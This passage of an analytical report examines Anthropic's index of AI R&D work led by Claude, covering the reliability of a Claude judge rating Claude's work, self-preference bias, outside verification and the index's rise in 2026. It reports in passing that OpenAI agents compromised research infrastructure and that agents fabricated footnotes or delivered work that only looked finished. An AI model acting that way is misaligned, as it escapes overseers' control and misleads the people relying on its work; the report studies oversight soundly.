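By this standard, Claude and the staff agreed only a little more often than chance would predict. This kind of agreement is often measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. An exact match of 59% against a chance level of 50% gives a kappa of about 0.18. A rater who rated every task AL3 would match one of the random raters 65% of the time and never differ by more than one level. Claude and the staff agreed less closely on both measures.

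The illustration is probably too harsh, though, because it assumes that employees' ratings follow the published split, which comes from the judge. Two people rating at random in those proportions would match 50% of the time, while Anthropic's employees, who know the work, matched only 35% of the time. Employees almost certainly spread their ratings more evenly across the levels. Suppose they put 10% of the work at AL1, 25% at AL2, 35% at AL3, 25% at AL4 and 5% at AL5. A judge that assigned levels at random in the published proportions would then match an employee about 32% of the time and come within one level about 78% of the time. The judge's actual 59% and 97% are good results by comparison, with a kappa of about 0.4.

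Claude may rate the work more accurately than a typical employee does, but the 59% and the 35% don't establish this. If employees each make their own mistakes, an accurate judge will match them more often than they match one another. But a judge that always gave the employees' most common answer would have the same advantage. With the invented spread above, a judge that rated everything AL3 would match employees 35% of the time, while two employees who rated at random would match each other only 26% of the time.

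The two published figures may not describe the same set of ratings. Suppose that for every category, 59% of employees would choose Claude's level, 19% the level above, 19% the level below, and the rest a level further away. Two employees picked at random would then match about 42% of the time, and any less even pattern that fits Claude's results would make them match more often. The reported figure is lower, at 35%. Perhaps few categories had two human raters, or those categories were unusually hard to rate, or Anthropic compared Claude with a combined rating from several employees. In any of these cases, the gap between 59% and 35% would be a poor measure of how much better Claude is at rating.

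The margin of error on the 59% depends on the number of ratings. With 100 independent comparisons, the margin would be about 10 percentage points either way, so the 59% would be hard to tell from 50%. With 1,000, the margin would be about 3 points. It would be wider if a few employees supplied most of the ratings, because each person's habits would then affect many comparisons.

### How rating errors change the 26%

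The agreement rates don't show whether employees tended to rate the work higher or lower than Claude did, and the 26% depends heavily on this. If there were 100 equally weighted categories and Claude put 26 at AL4, employees could rate all 26 one level lower, leaving nothing at AL4, and disagree with Claude on 15 others. The exact match would still be 59%. It would also be 59% if employees rated 38 of Claude's AL3 categories one level higher and disagreed on three others, which would put more than 60 categories at AL4. In both cases, 97% of the ratings could still fall within one level of Claude's. Anthropic could resolve this by reporting the share of work that its employees put at AL4.

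If employees' ratings can't settle the matter, the next best option is to calculate how large the judge's errors would have to be to matter. Let *t* be the true share of work at AL4, *u* the false upgrade rate (the fraction of lower-level work that the judge wrongly places at AL4), and *d* the false downgrade rate (the fraction of AL4 work that it wrongly places lower). The observed share is then *t*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *t*)*u*. Setting this to 26% and solving for *t* gives the following results.

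| False upgrades (*u*) | False downgrades (*d*) | True share at AL4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% |
| 5% | 15% | 26% |
| 5% | 30% | 32% |
| 15% | 5% | 14% |
| 15% | 15% | 16% |

With errors of 15% in both directions, the true share would be about 16%, or 18% if the judge never upgraded anything from below AL3. With 5% false upgrades and 15% false downgrades, the judge's estimate of the share would be almost exactly right, because the errors would cancel out.

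The February figure is a reason to doubt that the judge wrongly upgrades as much as 15% of AL3 work to AL4. At that rate, if half of February's work was at AL3, the judge would have put at least 7.5% of all work at AL4, but the published figure was under 1%. A constant error rate of 15% fits that figure only if less than about 7% of February's work was at AL3. This argument assumes that the judge rated both months in the same way, and that AL3 work was as easy to mistake for AL4 in February as in August. The second assumption is doubtful because, as Claude took on more of each task, more work probably came close to the border between the two levels, where a small misreading can change the rating.

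To measure the two error rates, Anthropic would need ratings it could treat as correct. Its employees' ratings are the obvious candidate, but METR (2026) found problems with similar evidence. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR criticized a staff survey about model use for its sample size, the granularity of its questions and its framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It also pointed to earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys, meaning answers that are neither too high nor too low on average.

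Employees can judge a narrow category in their own area more easily than a general question about productivity, so the index should have less error from coarse questions. But if two employees agree only 35% of the time, neither one's ratings can serve as the standard alone. Averaging several people's ratings of each category would cancel out many individual mistakes, but not a mistake that most of the staff share. In its own survey of AI use, published the same month as the review, METR (2026) compared several measures with one another, but cautioned that it had little way to test whether perceptions were accurate, even when they were consistent.

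### Claude judging Claude

Anthropic acknowledges that the judge may make the same errors as the model it checks. The judge might favor Claude, or it might miss the kinds of mistakes Claude tends to make.

Researchers call the first problem self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines it as a model's tendency to favor its own outputs over those of other models, and treats it as a direct threat to evaluations that use a model as judge. The bias is hard to measure. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may prefer its own text because that text is better. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier work suggesting another cause, which is that a judge favors text it can easily predict. Such a judge may reward familiar text even when less familiar text is more accurate.

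These studies apply only in part, because they mostly concern the quality of a piece of text, while Anthropic's judge decides how much of a task Claude did. But the judge still has to weigh contributions, and an agent usually writes many more words than an engineer. If an agent produces a long log and an engineer writes one sentence that points it to the right cause, that sentence may matter more than everything in the log. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* also cites research showing that length can influence a model's verdict. Familiarity could add to the problem, because the research agent that summarizes the evidence is also Claude, and the judge may give its summary more weight than an engineer's hurried messages.

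The 26% is not necessarily too high. The same paper reports that labels attributing text to the judge or to someone else can bias a judge in either direction. Anthropic's judge can hardly work without such labels, because its ratings depend on which parts of the work Claude did. If it undervalued work labeled as Claude's, the index would be too low.

The second worry, shared mistakes, would remain even if the judge were impartial. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that shared weights (the numerical settings inside a model), data and training may make the outputs of AI systems more alike than those of different people. The paper is about AI systems that do safety research, but the argument applies at least as strongly to copies of one model. If Claude tends to mistake a confident final report for a successful repair, the agent that made the repair, the research agent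 that described it and the judge that rated it could all make that mistake. Their agreement would then be little better than one opinion, and only the employees would be likely to notice the error.

### Why use a model as the rater

Despite these risks, Anthropic had good reasons to use a model. If a person needed two hours to read the evidence on each of the 378 categories, one round of ratings would take about 19 working weeks, and no employee knows all the categories well. Claude can go through the records for every category each month, which makes a regular index practical.

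A single judge also reads the scale the same way throughout. An engineer used to giving Claude detailed instructions may call them a "high-level request", while a colleague would call the same instructions close direction. If each team rated only its own work, a difference between two teams could come from how they read the scale. People's standards may also change over time. An employee who was impressed in February that Claude could finish a repair alone may expect it by August and rate the same work lower. A fixed judge avoids both problems, although it may consistently apply a mistaken standard.

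Reviewers can also run experiments on a model that would be hard to run on a person. To test directly for self-preference, they could give the judge the same evidence with Claude's name replaced by "a contractor" and see whether the level changes. They could also shorten the agent's logs, or have the judge rate a category 20 times to see how often the result varies, whereas a human rater would probably remember the previous answer.

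These advantages depend on keeping the same judge. If Anthropic replaces it with a newer model, the index may change because the new judge rates the same evidence differently. The company could guard against this by having both judges rate the same month before it switches.

### Checking the judge from outside

*Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* says that outside verification of the index requires a common method and a check on the judge by a third party or another company's model. Another company's model could not favor its own work, because Anthropic's records would contain none. Anthropic may not want to send its internal messages to a competitor, but it could run a model with publicly available weights on its own machines.

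A second model might still share many of Claude's blind spots. The Decoder describes a study by researchers in Tübingen, Hyderabad and Stanford, who measured how much more language models' errors overlap than their accuracy alone would predict. The overlap grew as models became more capable, and models tended to favor others that made similar mistakes. If two leading models both put a category at AL4, they may both be wrong for the same reason. If only the judge were replaced, Claude would still choose the evidence, so a proper test would have the other model search the records itself.

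Some checks don't need a rater. In another study, Anthropic had a model read transcripts of interactive sessions and sort them by type of work, then compared the results with automatically recorded data, such as whether a session had added any lines of code. The company could check the index in a similar way by counting how often a person stepped in between the first request and the final approval. If engineers typically correct Claude 30 times during a certain kind of repair, that category probably doesn't belong at AL4. The count would miss decisions made outside the recorded sessions, but it wouldn't depend on Claude's opinion of its own work.

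The most thorough check would come from the outside evaluators whom Anthropic plans to embed. It wants them to come from several organizations and to have access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. With that access, they could choose categories at random, interview the people who do the work and assign levels before looking at Claude's. A sample of 50 AL4 categories would be enough to distinguish a judge with 90% accuracy from one with 60%. They would also need a sample from AL3 to find false downgrades.

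For now, evaluators depend on a company's invitation. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes evidence on AI R&D automation as coming almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Some governments have recently passed transparency rules for frontier AI, but those rules don't focus on this kind of automation. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, proposed in June 2026, would go further by requiring frontier developers to involve outside evaluators and to keep publishing test results, risks and incidents, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*.

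Evaluators who are given access may still not be able to publish what they see. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the assessment that METR published in November. Confidentiality should be less of an obstacle for the index, because evaluators could publish their own estimate of the AL4 share and the judge's error rates without describing any tasks.

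## Which kinds of work Claude leads and which it does not

The 26% is a total for hundreds of categories, so it doesn't show which kinds of work Claude leads. Anthropic's example of AL4 is repairing a failed data pipeline, and other evidence suggests that this is typical. Claude does best when it is given a definite goal and a way to test whether it has reached it. It is much weaker at deciding which goals are worth pursuing.

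Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's June 2026 essay, *When AI builds itself*. The essay's latest results date from the spring, so some kinds of work may have moved up a level by August.

### From fixing a button to planning a quarter

Employees at Anthropic often get less specific assignments as they gain experience. A new engineer might get a request to fix a broken export button. A more experienced one might have to find out why the network slows down under heavy load and work out how to approach the problem. The most senior staff decide what the team should build next quarter.

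According to the essay, Claude could already handle engineering assignments in which people supplied the goal but not the method. In research, it could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. In both fields, it was still far behind them at choosing goals.

Investigating a slow network would count as AL4 if Claude carried it through under supervision. Planning the next quarter would count as AL2 or AL3 if Claude gathered user complaints and drafted options, and people chose among them. The AL4 work in August was therefore probably mostly engineering, such as repairs, with planning at a lower level.

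Repairs also suit Claude because there are many of them and people find them slow. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other software uses Claude, by a factor of a thousand. The drop in errors was a clear test of success. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, because understanding other people's code takes so long. That figure is hypothetical, since nobody would have done the work without Claude.

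Code review is a more mixed case. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase and looks for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This is a real gain, since the engineers who wrote the code had missed all of these bugs. But Claude would still have missed the other two-thirds, which is a good reason to keep human reviewers.

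OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers more kinds of work. It sorts the output of the company's researchers' coding agents using Epoch AI's task list, which has six categories, namely deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. In January the largest share of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August agents were producing more in every category, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share.

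This fits Anthropic's account, but the measure exaggerates the difference. OpenAI counted tokens, the word fragments that a model writes. A new program may run to thousands of lines, while a plan for next month's experiments may fit on a page. Even if agents did all of OpenAI's planning, it would be only a small part of their output.

Changes in researchers' behavior provide better evidence about technical help. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers also posted less in one of the main technical support channels, and as far as OpenAI knows, they did not take their questions to another channel run by people.

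### Making training code faster

Anthropic gives each model it releases the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible. The new version must pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, much as a researcher would in a series of small experiments.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

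The 52-fold speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training. Engineers have presumably already removed most of the obvious waste from the code for a large training run, so Anthropic can't train Claude 52 times as fast. The test is more useful for comparing models, because they all do the same task. In under a year, Claude went from slightly below what a researcher achieves in a working day to far above it.

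The comparison with people is less exact because Anthropic doesn't report how long Claude worked on the code, or how far a researcher would get in several weeks instead of one day.

The task also suits an AI agent unusually well because its results are easier to check than most research decisions. Each attempt gets an exact score based on its running time, and the checks reject code that is fast but wrong. Claude can therefore try hundreds of ideas without knowing beforehand which are promising.

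### A safety problem with a score

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude-powered agents had much more freedom. Researchers gave them an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings with other agents working in parallel, and used the results to plan further experiments.

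The researchers measured success against a floor and a ceiling. The floor was how well the weak supervisor did on its own, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. The score was the share of the gap between them that a method recovered:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. If the floor were 60% correct answers and the ceiling 80%, the humans' result would be about 65% and the agents' just over 79%.

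Two people working normal hours for a week put in about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total, so the result doesn't show that an agent does better research per hour. But an agent's hour cost only about $22, and many agents can work at once. A company that wants a problem solved will usually care more about the cost and the waiting time than about the number of hours.

Anthropic cautions that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it uses in its products, and that people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. These facts may be connected, because agents that spend 800 hours raising one score can easily find a method that suits the models and data used for scoring but works less well elsewhere. Somebody then has to notice the weakness and decide whether the method is still worth pursuing.

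Within those limits, the agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human contribution was to set the direction. The work inside the project therefore rates at least AL4. But the project is weak evidence for the index's rating of experiment design, because that rating depends on how staff usually design experiments, and most research problems don't come with a floor, a ceiling and a scoring rule.

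### Suggesting the next step

Anthropic's third test concerns decisions in ordinary research. The company examined Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended questions, such as what was behind repeated crashes in a training run or a model's low benchmark score. It found 129 moments when the researcher took the session off course for a while.

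Various Claude models then saw only the work up to that moment and suggested a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat the researcher 64% of the time in April 2026.

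With 129 moments, the rise of 13 percentage points has a margin of error of about 12 points, if we treat the two results as independent. The improvement is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger.

The 64% comes from moments that Anthropic chose because the researcher's decision left room for improvement, so it doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the company's researchers. In a test of 127 other moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

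These two results allow a rough estimate for research as a whole, assuming that every decision belongs to one of the two groups. If researchers go off course in one decision out of ten, Claude's suggestion would be better about 24% of the time. It would be better more than half the time only if researchers went off course in more than two-thirds of their decisions.

Hindsight probably distorts both results. The judge knew where the researcher's choice had led, but nobody had tried Claude's suggestion. Almost any alternative could look better than a choice that had failed, so the 64% is probably too high. The 20% is probably too low, because in those cases the judge was comparing Claude's suggestion with a choice that had worked.

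Claude can still help at this level of skill. A researcher who asks it for a second opinion may avoid a lot of wasted work, and loses little if the suggestion is bad. But the researcher needs much the same judgment to recognize a good suggestion as to find the next step unaided.

### Why people still choose problems and judge results

Anthropic says people still have better research taste, which includes picking problems worth solving, telling reliable results from doubtful ones and knowing when to give up on an approach.

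These decisions have no quick and reliable score. A company may need months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and it rarely learns what the alternative would have produced. That makes the skill hard to test. It is also hard to train, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can score accurately.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes the same difficulty with writing. It is hard to say what makes an article good, so companies find it hard to improve their models' writing step by step. The article adds that companies have less commercial reason to work on writing than on coding, because the United States has about five times as many software engineering jobs as writing jobs, and the engineering jobs pay nearly twice as much. That lack of commercial incentive doesn't apply to research taste, which AI companies have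 strong reason to want in their models.

Choosing a problem also requires knowledge from outside the task. Whether an experiment is worth a week on the cluster depends on what other teams are planning, how much computing power is free and what the next model needs most. One Anthropic employee said people's advantage lay in "seeing the bigger picture". Claude might get some of this knowledge from better records, but researchers often share it only in conversation.

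Results are also hard to judge because AI often produces work that looks finished when it isn't. In February 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI tried to hand over three real work tasks to AI agents. One was to rebuild the interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Claude Code quickly produced a working site, but many of its predictions were far from the original's, and some features were missing. A visitor who didn't know the original could easily have trusted the numbers.

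The second task was to write an article about survey results. The researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5 the data and two rounds of feedback, about forty comments in all. The article still had so many small errors that rewriting it from scratch seemed easier. The third task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes a person about two hours. ChatGPT Atlas, a web-browsing agent, copied the main text to one site but made up the footnotes.

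The agents did very badly at the third task, copying an article, even though it requires no research taste. This result doesn't fit the idea that AI takes over routine work and leaves judgment to people. Epoch AI notes that the tasks an AI can complete on a visual screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures suggest. Claude may lag in some of Anthropic's categories for similarly mundane reasons, such as software that is awkward to use.

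The researcher gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of completing each task by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by a date between late 2027 and early 2029, depending on the task. Models have improved since February, but when Epoch AI tested leading models on its own work tasks in November 2026, none met its standard for an employee. This is compatible with Claude leading a quarter of the work at Anthropic, because at AL4 a person can still correct Claude along the way. A model can therefore lead a task without being able to replace the person who used to do it.

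### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

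OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes of tasks from January to July, grouping them by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose, but more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Many of those were probably less clearly defined, and agents may have needed more help with them.

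This result and Anthropic's 26% count different things, so comparing them doesn't show which company has automated more of its research. If an engineer corrects Claude once during a six-hour repair and then approves the result, Anthropic can rate the work AL4, while OpenAI would count an intervention. If a researcher writes out every step in advance and the agent follows them without trouble, OpenAI would count no intervention, but Anthropic's judge model would probably assign AL3 because of the close human direction.

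The two companies also looked at different sets of work. OpenAI's figure covers only tasks that people gave to agents and the agents completed successfully. Anthropic's covers work of any length that its research agent found in staff records, including work done without AI. A company that gives agents only easy tasks could have a low rate of intervention as a result, but its share of work at AL4 would also be low.

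The periods also differ, since OpenAI's result combines about six months in which its agents were improving and Anthropic's covers only August. Ranking the companies would require rating the same kinds of work at both in the same month, using the same definition of human direction.

### Whether the gap will last

Some critics may accept that Claude does most of the routine work but think this matters little, because progress depends mainly on choosing what to work on. Anthropic answers that AI rarely advances through sudden insights. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is very good at that work.

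This answer is only partly convincing, because routine progress still needs judgment every day, even if it needs less inspiration than a new network design. Claude can do much of the fixing and retrying, but somebody has to decide what to scale up and whether a fault is worth fixing. The next-step test covered small decisions like these, and when the researcher had already chosen well, Claude's suggestions were usually no improvement.

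Anthropic also considers it possible that research taste is another ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires. People once doubted that AI could explain why a joke is funny or work out what somebody else believes, and models learned to do both. The rise from 51% to 64% on the next-step test could be an early sign that models are acquiring research taste too.

The essay also takes seriously the opposite possibility, that more computing power and data may never produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and that further progress would then need a new idea. Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall, because every ability it can measure has so far followed the same upward curve. But this is weaker evidence about judgment than about coding, because judgment is hard to measure.

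Outside evidence has a similar gap. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent AI research at Anthropic from speeding up further over the next year, but notes that much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers. A shortage of good research judgment could be a bottleneck that such tasks don't reveal.

People may also keep an important role even as AI learns their current tasks. For example, Epoch AI's staff prepare questions in advance for its podcast. If Claude became better at writing them, the staff's ability to ask good follow-ups during the conversation would matter more. Epoch AI expects this kind of shift to go surprisingly far, because nobody can list all the bottlenecks in a job before running into them, but it still expects AI to remove the last of them eventually.

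The gap will probably close faster for small decisions than for large ones, and Claude may well take over many of the small ones soon while people keep making the large ones for longer. Researchers choose a next step many times a day and often learn within hours whether it worked, so a company can collect thousands of examples and train a model on them. Decisions about what to build next year are harder to train on because they are rare and their results depend on many other factors.

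### Why no work is at AL5

To reach AL5, Claude would have to do a whole category of work reliably without help, and Anthropic would have to be willing to stop having people check the work. Reliability is harder to achieve for a category than for a single task. If an average category covers 40 sampled tasks and Claude needs help with four, engineers still have to supervise all 40, because they can't know beforehand which four will need help.

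Evidence from both companies suggests that agents are not yet reliable enough for most work. OpenAI's agents often needed help with longer tasks. In Anthropic's safety project, nobody could have told from the 97% score alone that the method would not transfer cleanly to larger models.

Developers' willingness to let AI lead work is a matter of policy. Kaplan writes that AI developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because it is uncertain whether models will reliably do what people intend. That rules out AL5 for the process as a whole, though not for a minor repair. OpenAI similarly says that its decision to proceed must depend on its ability to preserve human control.

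OpenAI had a recent reason for caution. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service used for training and then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Not having to approve a repair saves an engineer only a few minutes, which is a small gain compared with these disruptions.

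If Anthropic allows some work to reach AL5, the most likely candidates are tasks like restarting a failed job, where an automatic test can confirm the result and a mistake is easy to undo.

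## The rise from February to August and its possible causes

The share of AI R&D that Claude leads at Anthropic rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, the latest month with a published value. Reuters gave 1% for March, which may be a different date for the same starting point. If both dates are right, the share hardly changed in the first month, when a steady rise would have brought it to about 5%. It then rose by an average of five percentage points a month from March to August.

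Anthropic's staff changed models several times in this period. In February, Opus 4.6 was the company's most capable model and the one its staff used most, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month. By March, research staff were using Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.7 followed in the spring. By summer, the company had Mythos 5 and a somewhat stronger system it calls Model 2. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though it scored only about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, with wide error bars.

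### How low the starting point was

The February Risk Report mostly supports a low starting point. In it, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating AI R&D. But by then Anthropic's tests could barely show that the model fell short. Opus 4.6 came close to the maximum score on most tasks in one internal set of research problems. On a second set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic would have ruled out a match for an entry-level researcher if the score had been below 0.6.

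Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 had a better than even chance of replacing an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. Staff said the model could not manage an ambiguous, week-long task by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organization needed to set priorities. Their estimates of uplift, meaning how much more a person produces with AI than without it, ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice the output.

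METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows that the result was less clear than this. Five of the 16 had first given the model at least an even chance. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify their answers, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different standard, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. One never directly answered the question, and METR objected in May that Anthropic had counted this as a no.

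The wording was also a problem. The lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so someone who saw a 45% chance and someone who saw none would have given the same answer. The heading above the question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which may have nudged people toward a low answer. METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but it relied largely on outside evidence, such as its own tests and the absence, after months of public use, of credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field.

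Even a flawless survey of this kind could not have confirmed the index's February value, because a model can lead many kinds of task without being able to do anyone's whole job. Other passages in the Risk Report make a value under 1% look rather low. Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as reliable on a limited set of simpler tasks and said it was already working in some settings without a human operator. Some of that work sounds like AL4. It may be missing from the index because each category gets only one level, or because Anthropic rated February's work using July's list. A true share of a few percent in February seems quite possible.

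The direction of change is easier to confirm. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated R&D. METR had seen extensive private data, so its judgment is good outside evidence that a lot changed between February and July, although it doesn't show how much the index should have risen.

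### Code and coding sessions

Anthropic has published three other series that cover parts of the same period.

| Series | What it counts | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code share | Share of code that Claude wrote | Over 80% (May 2026) | Over 90% (September 2026) |
| Code volume | Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times (second quarter of 2026) | Over 45 times (third quarter of 2026) |
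| Session success | Open-ended coding sessions in which Claude succeeded without correction | About 26% (November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |

The May figure for code share covers lines that engineers merged into Anthropic's production code. Anthropic calls it conservative, because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the lines not attributed to Claude include code that other programs generated. The company's leaders had already estimated 90% or more by a looser count that included scripts and experimental code. The September figure comes from a securities filing, which Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). That figure is for "code contributions", and if this means the looser count, the share may not have risen since May.

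Code volume has grown much more. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's chart then shows it at about 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The filing puts the third quarter at more than 45 times that level. A more than fivefold jump in one quarter is so large that a change in what Anthropic counts may explain part of it.

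If engineers still wrote as much code by hand as they did in 2024, Claude's share would be about 88% at 8 times the 2024 volume and about 98% at 45 times. The share is therefore close to 100% and would barely change even if Claude's output grew several times over.

Code volume has no upper limit, but Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. A model may use more lines than a person for the same function, and engineers ask for tools they would never have bothered to write themselves. If, for example, Claude's code were 1.5 times as long as necessary and half of it served purposes that hardly matter, eight times as much code would contain only about 2.7 times as much useful work.

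Coding is also only part of the job. If an engineer spends half the week coding and Claude makes that half eight times as fast, the week's work gets done 1.8 times as fast. If Claude makes it 45 times as fast, the overall gain is still just under twofold, because the other half takes as long as before. The large rise in code volume over the summer could therefore have added little to what each engineer achieved.

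Session success is closer to what the index measures. Another copy of Claude reads each session with Claude Code and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The 76% applies to the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Such a session resembles AL4 work, but it may be only part of a larger task that a person directs. The figure also leaves out all work people did without Claude Code. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the success rate in the short term. As engineers learn what Claude can do, they may bring it harder problems, which would hide some of its improvement.

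The three series rose at different times. Claude's share of the code went from low single digits in early 2025 to over 80% by May 2026. Success on open-ended sessions rose mostly between November and May, and the index mostly between roughly March and August. This order makes sense because Claude could write most of the code for a task well before it could complete open-ended sessions reliably. It needs that reliability to lead a whole category of work.

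### How small improvements can move a large share

The rise from 1% to 26% may reflect a much smaller change in Claude itself, because many categories may have been just below the AL4 threshold and crossed it together.

Suppose a category reaches AL4 when Claude can finish at least 90% of its tasks without close direction. Suppose also that, out of 100 categories, Claude meets that standard in one, finishes 80% to 90% of the tasks in 25, 70% to 80% in 40, and less than 70% in the rest. If a new model raises the rate by ten percentage points in every category, the share of categories at AL4 rises from 1% to 26%. Another ten points would raise it to 66%.

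Small gains in accuracy at each step can also produce large gains in how often Claude finishes a long task without help. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If Claude gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete the task unaided only 36% of the time. At 98% per step it succeeds 67% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Agents often catch their own mistakes, so the real effect is probably weaker.

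Some evidence suggests that many of Anthropic's categories were close to AL4 early in the year. If success on open-ended sessions rose evenly from November to May, it was already around 50% in February, when almost no category counted as led by Claude. That rate is poor for an agent that is supposed to work under light supervision, but it is not far below what such work requires. The published ratings can't confirm that the categories were close to AL4, because AL3 covers both tasks that Claude almost leads and tasks in which people still make dozens of decisions.

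METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, also suggests a smaller change than the index does. Anthropic puts it at 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and says it has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow to about 2.8 times its starting value in six months. This estimate is rough, because METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

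If the next large group of categories needs research taste, Claude could also get better at them for months without moving the index.

### Better models, better tools and new habits

Most of the rise probably came from better models. In the February survey, which had its faults, most of the staff doubted that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher even after three months of work on its tools. They evidently did not think better tools alone would be enough, at least for a whole job.

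A second poll soon afterward supports the same conclusion. In March, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, compared with twice as much for Opus 4.6 in the earlier survey. Tools and habits are very unlikely to have changed enough in a few weeks to explain the difference. But the two surveys polled different groups, and Anthropic had deliberately included people outside its most enthusiastic users in the first. Anthropic also expects the true gain in March was somewhat below four times.

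Tools have mattered in the past. Code volume began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code itself. A model that can run its code can see the error message and try again, so the same model gets more done. Code volume climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer.

More recent evidence comes from Wilmers and colleagues, who followed the same Anthropic employees over time and found that each person's output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Following individuals avoids crediting the tools for differences between people, since the most productive people may be the first to try new tools. It doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of the models, because Claude was improving in the same months. People may also adopt a tool just when they have a lot of work that suits it.

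Computing power may also have contributed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argues that AI companies get more out of the same model than their customers do because they run it with far more computing power. An engineer who can start ten agents on a bug and keep the best fix needs to give less direction than an engineer with only one agent.

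Engineers' habits affect the index directly, because a task can move from AL3 to AL4 just because an engineer stops checking every step. Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year. Better models could explain this decline, but so could growing trust or a lack of time.

A change of habits isn't enough by itself to explain the rise. One employee told Anthropic in the spring that they hadn't written any code for about five months. They had therefore stopped by around the end of 2025, yet the index was still under 1% in February. People can let Claude write all their code and still direct it closely.

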